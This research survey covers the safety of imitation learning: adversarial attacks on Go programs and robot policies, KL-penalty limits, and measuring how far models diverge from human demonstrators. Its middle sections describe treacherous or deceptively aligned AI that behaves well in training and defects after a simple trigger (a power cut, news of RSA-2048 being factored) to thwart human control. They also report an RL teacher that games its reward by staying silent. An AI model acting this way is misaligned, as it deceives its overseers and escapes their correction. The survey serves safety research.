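*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacked a more recent policy, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, on LIBERO by adding a patch to what the camera sees. The policy failed on 14.5% of attempts with no patch and on 20.8% with a harmless one. With full access to the model, an earlier attack raised the failure rate to 58.0%, and the new one raised it to 100% in all four groups of tasks. Two earlier attacks that didn't use the model's internals reached only 31.3% and 26.0%, so keeping the weights secret seems to help, though it doesn't guarantee protection.

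### Go programs and three attempts at defence

The most thorough study of attack and defence comes from the board game Go. The Go programs studied learn by playing against themselves, so they are not imitators, but they are strong networks whose weights stay fixed during play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman. Amateurs can beat this opponent, but it lures KataGo into serious blunders, most of which involve a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Human experts learned to use the same attack, which also worked on other Go programs without the opponent being retrained.

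*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

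| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 search steps per move. The first attacker in the table took 6% as much computing power to train as its victim, and the separately trained one took less than 5%. More search helped the victim in some cases. For example, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when its victim used 4,096 steps.

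Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. The program produced by the nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but small variations on the same ring strategy defeated it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against an opponent who adapts.

If an ideal mixture included a hypothesis that evaluates rings correctly, that hypothesis would gain weight after each informative loss. Gradient descent does not guarantee a similar shift, even toward a rule that amateurs learn easily. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defenders that update while the attacker is still learning.

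Results for language models are more hopeful. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained models against automated attackers, and their resistance to *prompt injection* (instructions planted in text the model reads) rose almost steadily on held-out tests. However, the attackers often converged on a narrow range of strategies, and the Go defenders also looked strong until someone trained a new opponent against them.

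### Do Bayesian networks resist attack?

An input that fools one of a Bayesian neural network's weight settings might not fool the others, so averaging their predictions could make the network hard to attack. Carbone and co-authors argued for such robustness, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) addresses the same question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that a Bayesian network was much more robust than an ordinary one, but they built the attacks against an ordinary network, whereas a real attacker would target the Bayesian one.

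In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked Bayesian neural networks directly with fairly simple methods and found them highly vulnerable. These included networks whose posterior came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the computationally intensive sampler that Izmailov and colleagues used as their reference, so a poor approximation to the posterior is unlikely to explain the vulnerability. Feng and colleagues also report conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had claimed robustness. Attacks also defeated systems that used the network's uncertainty to detect altered images, an ability close to what an imitator would need to know when to ask.

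The network's errors on slightly altered photographs don't contradict the mixture's guarantee, because two of its premises don't hold. A person still recognises the altered photographs, but perhaps no weight setting with appreciable posterior probability does. The network also receives no correct labels for them, so its posterior never moves toward a setting that classifies them correctly.

### Measuring regret in language models

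In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models learn from feedback in their prompts when an adversary may choose that feedback. In each round, the model outputs a probability for each available action and is then shown the loss for every action. Its next prompt includes the full history of losses. Regret here, much as in the bandit problems, is the model's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. A learner passes the test if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then goes to zero.

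GPT-4 and GPT-4o passed in most cases, whether the costs were random, followed a trend or came from repeated games against other models. Their regret was sometimes lower than that of two standard algorithms with proven guarantees. GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o over 500 rounds, giving it only the running total of each action's losses to shorten the prompt. With uniformly random losses, its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for the two standard algorithms. At 0.85, doubling the number of rounds multiplies regret by 1.8, not far from the factor of 2 that would count as failure.

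GPT-4 had clearer trouble with two adversarial sequences. In one, the action with the lower loss alternated every round, with some noise. GPT-4 had handled a noiseless version easily by predicting the alternation. In the other, the action to which GPT-4 gave the higher probability always had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of 0. If the higher probability is 0.7 in every round, the expected loss is 7 per round, while the better fixed action averages at most 5, so regret grows by at least 2 per round. Good algorithms limit regret by keeping the probabilities close to 50:50.

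Park and colleagues repeated each sequence 20 times and could not reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This does not show that it did, since no finite experiment can settle how regret grows in the long run. Both models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Park and colleagues then trained transformers directly to minimise regret, and the regret of these models grew slowly on both hostile sequences. They also proved that training a transformer with a single attention layer this way can produce a standard algorithm with a worst-case guarantee. The proof does not extend to large language models.

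## Do trained networks share the ideal imitator's weaknesses?

An ideal imitator can go wrong even with no attacker in its environment. A Bayes mixture keeps some weight on simple behaviour it has had no chance to rule out, and its hypotheses may include some that predict well until an error would be advantageous. Both weaknesses come from considering every hypothesis, so a network that closely approximated the mixture would have them too.

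### Simple behaviour in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2025) studied how well the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning restrains an assistant when the base model is a Bayes mixture.

Suppose a demonstrator always chooses A, and a mixture has learned this from a million demonstrations. The mixture also includes a copy of the correct hypothesis that behaves identically until the first power cut and then chooses B forever. The copy's program is ten bits longer, so it has 1/1,024 of the original's weight. No power cut has happened yet, so the demonstrations haven't changed that ratio. When the power does fail, the mixture gives B a probability of about 0.001. If the system then chooses B, only the copy still fits the history, and the mixture predicts B with certainty from then on. A policy that always chooses B after a power cut therefore has a total KL divergence of 6.9 nats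 from the mixture, however many times it acts, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, who never chooses B.

Theorem 1 of the paper replaces "choose B" with "earn nearly as much reward as possible". Let U be the function that scores an agent's history, E an event that happens now for the first time, and v any score below the best that the mixture expects to be achievable. Then some policy has an expected score above v and satisfies

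KL(policy ‖ mixture) < ( K(U) + K(E) + K(v·M) + d ) / ln 2.

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a given object, M is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The proof gives every hypothesis a copy that matches it until E happens and then follows a high-scoring policy. The copy's program needs the original program plus code for U, for recognising E, and for searching through policies. The search is computable only if it is also given the number v·M. If the extra code is Δ bits long, each copy has at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of its original's weight, and it keeps that share until E happens. The loss of weight from moving to the copies therefore happens only once.

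If Δ were 200 bits, the limit would be 289 nats over the agent's whole life, or less than 0.0003 nats per action over a million actions. The formula doesn't include the demonstrator's character or the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations leave fewer simple events that have never happened, so K(E) rises, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

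The theorem is alarming only with further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent in the real world whose score, the sum of its rewards, takes very little code to specify. They assume that the only way to get near-maximal reward permanently is to thwart human control, and that the agent can work this out. It can then wait for a simple unprecedented event and switch to pursuing that reward.

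An imitator that only samples from the mixture is in much less danger, since it would follow a copy with probability about 2<sup>−Δ</sup>. The danger comes from adding an optimiser that searches for such cases. Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy instead.

### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether any of this happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. A reinforcement learner that started from this model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

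They first tried the usual constant penalty for each token's divergence from the base model. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty big enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the policy's architecture that capped the total divergence over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

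With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and because an empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, the teacher got a steady reward. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used nearly all of the 10 nats to move toward silence, with moderate success. The first few responses used most of the nats. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, much as the mixture predicted B after the first B.

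When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total divergence budget fixed, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

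| Pair | First one better | First one more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler. The base model may also have made silence more likely than it was among the people whose text it learned from. If a policy always does something that the base model does with probability p, its divergence from the base model is at least ln(1/p). So if a policy within 10 nats of the base model always does something, the base model must give it a probability of at least e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000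 such conversations. They therefore guess that the agent, though within 10 nats of the base model, is more than 10 nats away from the process that generated the data.

This is a guess about what the training text contains, since nobody counted. It also assumes that the agent shows the behaviour nearly always. If the agent did it in only half of its conversations, a 10-nat budget would allow a base-model probability as low as one in two billion. Web text contains plenty of broken transcripts with missing lines, so the base model might correctly assign some probability to empty replies.

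Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't verify one step of their argument. In the theorem, the high-reward policy is simple *because* it maximises reward, since "find whatever scores best" is a short instruction. In the experiment, the teacher's best strategy is probably silence, which is simple for unrelated reasons. They also say that the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak to test the theory directly.

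In the comments on Cohen and colleagues' LessWrong post about the paper, one reader doubted that imitation breaks down sooner than reward does, arguing that an agent that can work out what will earn reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another replied that reward extends further, because someone might reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't take the steps toward it themselves.

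### Hypotheses that wait for an opportunity

The copies in the proof of Theorem 1 are harmless unless an optimiser searches for them. Treacherous hypotheses would be dangerous even to a pure imitator. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior might give them a lot of weight, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) presents the argument at greater length.

The prior covers every program, including short ones that simulate whole universes, some of which would contain intelligent beings. These beings might work out that a predictor is running their universe as one of its hypotheses and using the output to make decisions. They could then broadcast data of the kind such predictors see, choosing at random among the places where a prediction would matter. Some would match the predictor's data by luck, and their hypothesis would gain weight with each correct prediction. At a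 critical moment, they would broadcast a false prediction that served their own interests, such as one that led people to build an AI working for them.

The treacherous hypothesis may have an advantage over an honest one, which has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. If, for illustration, there were 2<sup>60</sup> possible places and predictions mattered in only 2<sup>20</sup> of them, the honest hypothesis would need 60 bits to specify the location and the beings would need only 20. This would increase the treacherous hypothesis's relative weight by a factor of 2<sup>40</sup>, before accounting for the bits needed to specify the beings.

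Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a third hypothesis has the same advantage and is shorter, so it should have more weight. It assumes that the data come from a random place where predictions matter, but it leaves out the beings, and it contains nothing with a reason to make a false prediction. They add that if the version with beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. Their reply depends on whether a short program can pick out the places where predictions matter without describing anyone to whom they matter, and neither side has proved whether one can.

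Other writers are divided on the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to give it some credence because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer, and an attacker may be able to exploit that mistake. He still has many reservations. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it without having the power to run it. A reply there argues that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* proposes that a more general argument works without Solomonoff's predictor, in which case changing the prior might not help.

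For a learner that uses Vanessa Kosoy's query algorithm, the number of queries depends on ε/δ, the treacherous hypotheses' total weight divided by the correct one's. In the comments on his post, michaelcohen pointed out that one query can eliminate a single treacherous hypothesis when it errs, whatever its weight, so only a large number of such hypotheses would require many queries. Christiano answered that the number of treacherous hypotheses follows from their weight. If one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with up to 100 meaningless bits produces around 2<sup>100</sup> treacherous programs, none longer than the honest one.

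Kosoy suggested lowering the ratio with a different prior, which draws a hypothesis from Solomonoff's prior and passes its output through a randomly wired machine with many states. An honest hypothesis then needs little extra complexity to find the data's location. Christiano was wary because an attacker can exploit any mistake the designer makes. Kosoy thought most errors in a prior would affect ε and δ in similar ways.

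### What changes with a single hypothesis?

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so the argument matters in practice only if it applies to some approximation, which a commenter on Wyeth's post noted it may or may not do. Christiano, replying under michaelcohen's post, thought that searching for a neural network was like searching for the single best hypothesis, and that efficient systems would probably run one hypothesis most of the time.

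If a trained network is like a single sample from the posterior, its predictions involve no vote among hypotheses. Suppose the only hypotheses that still fit after training are treacherous ones with total weight ε and the correct one with weight δ. The sampled network is then treacherous with probability ε/(ε + δ), which is about 1% if ε/δ is 0.01, 50% if it is 1, and almost 100% if it is 2<sup>100</sup>. Kosoy's algorithm can't help because it needs several hypotheses to compare. By Christiano's estimate, running enough networks for that comparison would multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ.

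Keeping a few hypotheses isn't enough either. A commenter in the same thread described a case with ten billion equally weighted policies, of which one is honest and the rest secretly pursue their own goals. The dishonest policies know that the demonstrator owns a hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves, so they copy him until he is distracted, and then they all choose the action that kills him. If α is far above one in ten billion, the pessimistic imitator's top set almost certainly leaves out the honest policy. The policies in the set then all agree, so the imitator takes the fatal action without asking the demonstrator. After that, nobody can answer its queries, and its posterior moves toward the hypothesis that the demonstrator meant to die.

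Gradient descent also isn't a random draw from the posterior. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the idea of deceptive alignment with several co-authors in 2019, argued in the thread that local search finds the easiest model with good training behaviour, so the existence of a correct model somewhere is little reassurance. He gave a simple model of why a treacherous network might be easier to find. If two agents have the same planning machinery but different goals, their program lengths differ by roughly the difference in the lengths of their goals. Almost any goal leads to good behaviour in training if the agent expects to be worse off later for behaving badly, so training doesn't favour one such goal over another. An honest agent, however, needs the intended goal written out in full.

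Kosoy objected that this works only if the agent can distinguish training from deployment. She suggested training on artificial worlds drawn from the same prior as the real one. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would see text from the internet, and could use it to look up the year or check whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a large number that nobody yet knows how to factor. A treacherous agent could wait for that news, which, like the power cut, is a simple event that no training example can contain.

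So gradient descent sets the ratio that matters for a network, and nobody has measured that ratio. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalise in ways we don't endorse. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* agrees that it is still poorly understood which of several models with identical behaviour training tends to produce.

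We have better evidence about the other weakness, because the silent teacher experiment shows that at least one real base model allows simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. But a network gives every token some positive probability, so this can happen even if the network doesn't resemble a mixture. A reader of Cohen and colleagues' LessWrong post compared the result to adversarial examples, where an optimiser also finds an extreme outcome a short distance from something trusted. Better models should have less of this weakness if it comes from ordinary error, but Theorem 1 implies that more data will hardly help if it comes from Bayesian open-mindedness. The experiment used only one base model, so it can't distinguish these causes.

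### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter think pure imitation would very probably not lead to human extinction. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity", they write, and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. They argue that an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation, and that an advanced imitator should be a good one. They then answer six arguments to the contrary, including Christiano's.

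Two of these arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2008 he argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that some goal-directed part of the system must make them. He claimed this part would do best by seizing resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so its simplest model of its own actions doesn't extend beyond the computation. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that a simulated plan stays a simulation. If part of the network works out which emails would get a computer built, it only produces numbers in memory and doesn't send the emails.

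Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It looks like you're trying to take over the world* suggests another route, in which an imitator of human text comes to treat its own past as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows a plan that would work outside the story.

David Krueger argued in 2019 that an imitator might learn to "achieve X optimally" because that is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". This is close to the reasoning behind Theorem 1, which Cohen and Hutter also helped to write, but their objection to Krueger's argument is compatible with the theorem. They point out that no person has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal, so the data count against a hypothesis of optimal behaviour. A hypothesis that is human in most contexts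 and optimal in a few special ones fits the data but is more complex. The Δ bits in Theorem 1 measure this complexity, which makes an imitator unlikely to sample the hypothesis but is too small to stop an optimiser that searches for it.

Cohen and Hutter give most space to deceptive alignment, Hubinger's scenario of an agent inside the network that behaves well during training to protect its goals. The examples in Hubinger's 2019 paper all involve reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter doubt that they carry over to imitation. They argue that an agent inside an imitator has no need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next weight update, because nothing after that point affects how well it predicts. They also argue that it couldn't protect itself. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, which they say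 a rock could do, so gradient descent would gradually turn its weights to something more useful. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when different parts of the network share weights.

The opening argument of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* has drawn the sharpest criticism. When Grilo (2024) shared a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been *able* to. The historical record contains no data on what people would do with that ability, so we can't infer from it that a faithful copy would decline to use it. Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe, but because he doubts they would become powerful enough, and he thinks it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run.

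Someone in the thread replied that few people want such power, that people gain power gradually, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. Matthew answered that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. He was "pretty confident" that most people would not want extinction, but he called that an extrapolation into conditions no one has experienced. Cohen and Hutter also assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well, which requires it to be accurate in those conditions.

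## Can we measure how far a trained imitator is from its demonstrators?

If a trained network doesn't inherit the mixture's bounds, a developer could still try to measure how far it is from the people it copies. Developers already track log loss on held-out text or actions, but this loss doesn't give the distance, because part of it comes from the demonstrators' own unpredictability.

### Loss is entropy plus divergence

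Let p(a) be the demonstrator's probability for action a in some situation, and q(a) the imitator's. The imitator's expected log loss is

Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) · (−ln q(a)) = H(p) + KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator).

The entropy H(p) is the loss a perfect copy would have. If the demonstrator chooses A 70% of the time and the imitator gives A a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.693 nats, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence.

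In that example we could find the entropy by watching the demonstrator many times in the same situation. The same situation rarely recurs in text, so we have the same problem as with the coins tossed once each. If the coins are fair, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it entropy. If instead each coin always lands the same way and has a marking that shows which, a network that predicts 0.5 because it hasn't learned to read the markings has the same loss, but all of it is divergence.

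Even without knowing the entropy, we can subtract the losses of two imitators on the same test data to learn which one is closer to the demonstrators on average and by how much, because the entropy cancels. The loss is also an upper limit on the divergence, since the entropy of discrete choices is never negative, but for language that limit is very loose.

### Estimating the entropy of text

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character in a stretch of text. The easier the guessing, the lower the entropy, and the results gave upper and lower bounds. Thomas Cover and Roger King got tighter bounds in 1978 by asking people to bet on the next character.

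Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play Shannon's text-prediction game with up to about 10,000 characters of context. Shannon had concluded from his results that the entropy per character levels off at around 100 characters of context. On web text, the models' loss was still falling at 10,000, although on poems it did seem to level off. One of the four models, a small network that Scheibner and colleagues had pretrained themselves and not trained further, behaved much like the others.

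The remaining entropy in some kinds of text has been estimated at less than half a bit per character, or about 1.7 nats per token. The true entropy could be far lower, so the divergence could be anywhere from zero to nearly 1.7 nats per token, or nearly 1,700 nats across a thousand tokens. The earlier safety argument required a total divergence of about 0.01 nats to keep the probability of a disaster below 1%.

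Two other results don't establish that the models are close to the truth. Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, but similar networks trained on similar web text could share their errors. In three of the four, the average entropy of the model's own predictions also matched its loss. The same is true of the network that can't read the coins' markings, whose entropy and loss are both 0.69 although the outcome of every toss is certain. Scheibner and colleagues also point out that a close fit isn't the only explanation for the match.

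Another method is to extrapolate. Researchers train networks of increasing size and fit their losses with a curve such as

loss = c + b · x<sup>−a</sup>,

where x is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. These fits are called *scaling laws*. The constant c is the predicted loss of an infinitely large network, so one can read it as the entropy and treat the rest of the loss as divergence. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) cites a 2018 paper that took neural networks' loss "at infinity" as a new bound on the entropy rate.

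The constant is hard to estimate from real losses. For example, the curves 2.0 + x<sup>−0.2</sup> and 1.8 + 1.185 · x<sup>−0.142</sup> never differ by more than 0.03 nats as x grows from 1 to 1,000, so it would take very clean data to choose between them. But the largest network's divergence is 0.25 nats per token under the first curve and 0.44 under the second, a difference of almost 200 nats over a thousand tokens.

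Even if we knew c exactly, it would be the limit for one family of networks, and that limit may be higher than the entropy. If every network in the family reads only the last 100 characters, c can't fall below the entropy given 100 characters, and we have just seen that longer contexts improve prediction. The estimated divergence leaves out any error that the whole family shares, because c already includes it.

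To show that an imitator's divergence from its demonstrators is small, we need a guaranteed lower bound on the demonstrators' entropy. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on how large this bound can be for methods that work from how often samples repeat and must be reliable for every possible distribution. With N samples, the bound can't be much more than 2 ln N. For a million documents and 98% confidence, it is at most 33 nats per document, whereas a model's loss on a thousand-token document can be over a thousand nats. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no future model could predict much better, so it isn't surprising that such proofs are infeasible.

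### Comparing samples

A tester can avoid needing the entropy by comparing the imitator's output directly with the demonstrators'. One way is to collect equal numbers of human and machine texts, train a classifier on some of them to tell the two apart, and measure its accuracy on the rest. No classifier's accuracy can exceed ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so an accuracy of *a* implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1.

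The classifier's accuracy *a* also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence. Replacing each text with the classifier's prediction can only discard information, so the divergence between the distributions of predictions is at most the divergence between the distributions of texts. If the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of text, the lower bound is (2*a* − 1) · ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

| Classifier accuracy | Total variation is at least | KL divergence is at least |
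| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.34 nats |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.21 nats |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.50 nats |

An accuracy of 50% is much harder to interpret, because the classifier may be weak. Even the best possible classifier can score near 50%. If an imitator matches its demonstrator except in one conversation in a million, where it does something the demonstrator never does, that classifier is right 50.00005% of the time.

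Longer samples make small differences easier to detect. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) treats detection as a statistical test between two sources, in which the probability of missing machine text falls exponentially with length, at a rate set by the KL divergence. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a thousand tokens give 10 nats, and the best possible detector, which would have to know both distributions exactly, would miss roughly one machine text in 22,000.

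*MAUVE* (2021) compares how human and machine texts are distributed across clusters. A language model turns each text into a vector, an algorithm groups the vectors into clusters, and the tester calculates the share of the human texts and the share of the machine texts that fall in each cluster. This gives one histogram for the human texts and one for the machine texts. MAUVE then measures how far each histogram is from blends of the two in different proportions, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the histograms are identical.

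Blending keeps every divergence finite, which makes the score stable but hides the kind of difference that matters most for safety. Suppose the demonstrators never produce text in cluster B and the imitator does so one time in a hundred. The divergence from imitator to demonstrators is infinite, but the divergences from an equal blend are 0.005 for the demonstrators (P) and 0.002 for the imitator (Q), which MAUVE converts to 0.995 and 0.998. The score also doesn't reflect any difference between texts in the same cluster.

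The most direct comparison is to ask many people the same question, ask the imitator many times, and compare how often each answer comes up. The human frequencies also give the entropy, so this method solves the original problem when there are few possible answers. With 100 people and two options, the standard error of the human frequencies is at most five percentage points. The method doesn't work for paragraphs, since hardly any two people would write the same one, and it can't estimate how often people give an answer that nobody in the sample chose.

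### Turing tests

A Turing test uses a person as the classifier. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Llama-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same prompt. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. GPT-4.5 is an assistant with further training, but the university's account doesn't specify which version of Llama was used.

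An exact copy would win 50% of these games, so GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is evidence that it differs from the human participants. Reversing the judges' verdicts would identify GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time. The persona evidently matched the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did.

The results may depend on how long judges have. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication by Jones and Bergen that used 15-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Judges identified GPT-5 correctly 41% of the time, closer to chance. The paper's own test of GPT-4-Turbo had no time limit, and only one judge in 37 games got it wrong. Both models are assistants, but GPT-4-Turbo is much older, so we can't attribute the difference to time alone.

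A result at chance is also limited evidence that an imitator matches people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested another assistant, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish, where the researchers expected it to do worse than in English. Over 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Excluding the undecided games, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 69%, so the test can't exclude a fairly large difference. The researchers also told the model roughly how many words the human's answer contained, which is help a real imitator wouldn't get.

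When the judges relied on language, such as slang or missing commas, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal memories and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

Judges can do badly because the texts are alike or because they miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations. They collected answers from people and from two assistants, GPT-4 and GPT-5, to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each judge saw one human and one machine answer and had to pick out either the human one or the machine one. The sensitivity score is 0 when judges guess.

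| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges' sensitivity | 1.10 to 1.36 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Same model as judge | −1.11 to 0.79 | 2.01 to 2.09 |
| Simple classifier's accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

The classifier used only about a dozen features, including length, typos and punctuation. People found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4, but the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. So a large part of GPT-5's success came from judges missing differences that the classifier could detect. Those differences may not matter much for safety, though, since a divergence doesn't weight differences by the harm they cause. An imitator that never makes typos is easy to detect but not obviously dangerous.

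### Base models and assistants

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained classifiers to distinguish the replies from human ones. Accuracy was at least 85% in the standard setup, and still 70–80% after they tried several ways to make the replies more human, including generating 20 candidates and keeping the least detectable. By the table above, 85% accuracy on single replies implies a divergence of at least 1.2 nats per reply, even though each reply was only one sentence long.

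The hardest models to detect were base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families. But base Llama and Apertus were also among the models that differed from people on the most topics and emotions, so replies can be hard for the classifier to detect and still differ from what people write. A larger model did no better.

These results also depend on the sampling settings. Pagan and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.8, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1.25 and rescales. An imitator that had correctly learned a 70% preference for A would then choose A 74% of the time. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode was very close to human style at temperature 1 and among the worst at temperature 0. Tests of a network's text therefore measure the network and its sampler together. The best model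 overall in that benchmark was again a base model, from the Llama 3.1 family.

Other work suggests the same. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base models and their further-trained versions the same human-written openings, and found less verbatim overlap with human text in the further-trained versions' continuations. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) argues that current detectors mostly react to the effects of further training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

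*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the clearest step-by-step measurement. It reports the total variation distance between a specified distribution and a model's repeated samples. For the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released the whole training pipeline, the distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The target was a stated distribution, not a group of people, but an imitator needs the same skill to copy a demonstrator who chooses at random. Base models weren't reliable either, and all those tested failed with five options.

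### Models fitted to human choices

Psychology experiments are a better setting for measuring imitation because many people face the same task and have few options. Binz and others (*Nature*, 2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 language model to predict people's choices, using millions of choices from 160 such experiments. Centaur is therefore much closer to a pure imitator than an assistant is.

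One of its tests is the two-step task, in which a first choice leads by chance to one of two second choices, and the second choice may earn a reward. Some people plan using the structure of the task (a *model-based* strategy), others repeat whatever was rewarded (*model-free*), and many do both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical analysis, reports that Centaur's average log loss in predicting people's choices on this task is 0.51. Giving the two options equal probability would result in 0.69. We can't tell how much of the 0.51 comes from randomness in people's choices, because each participant has a different history of choices and rewards, so the exact situation seldom recurs.

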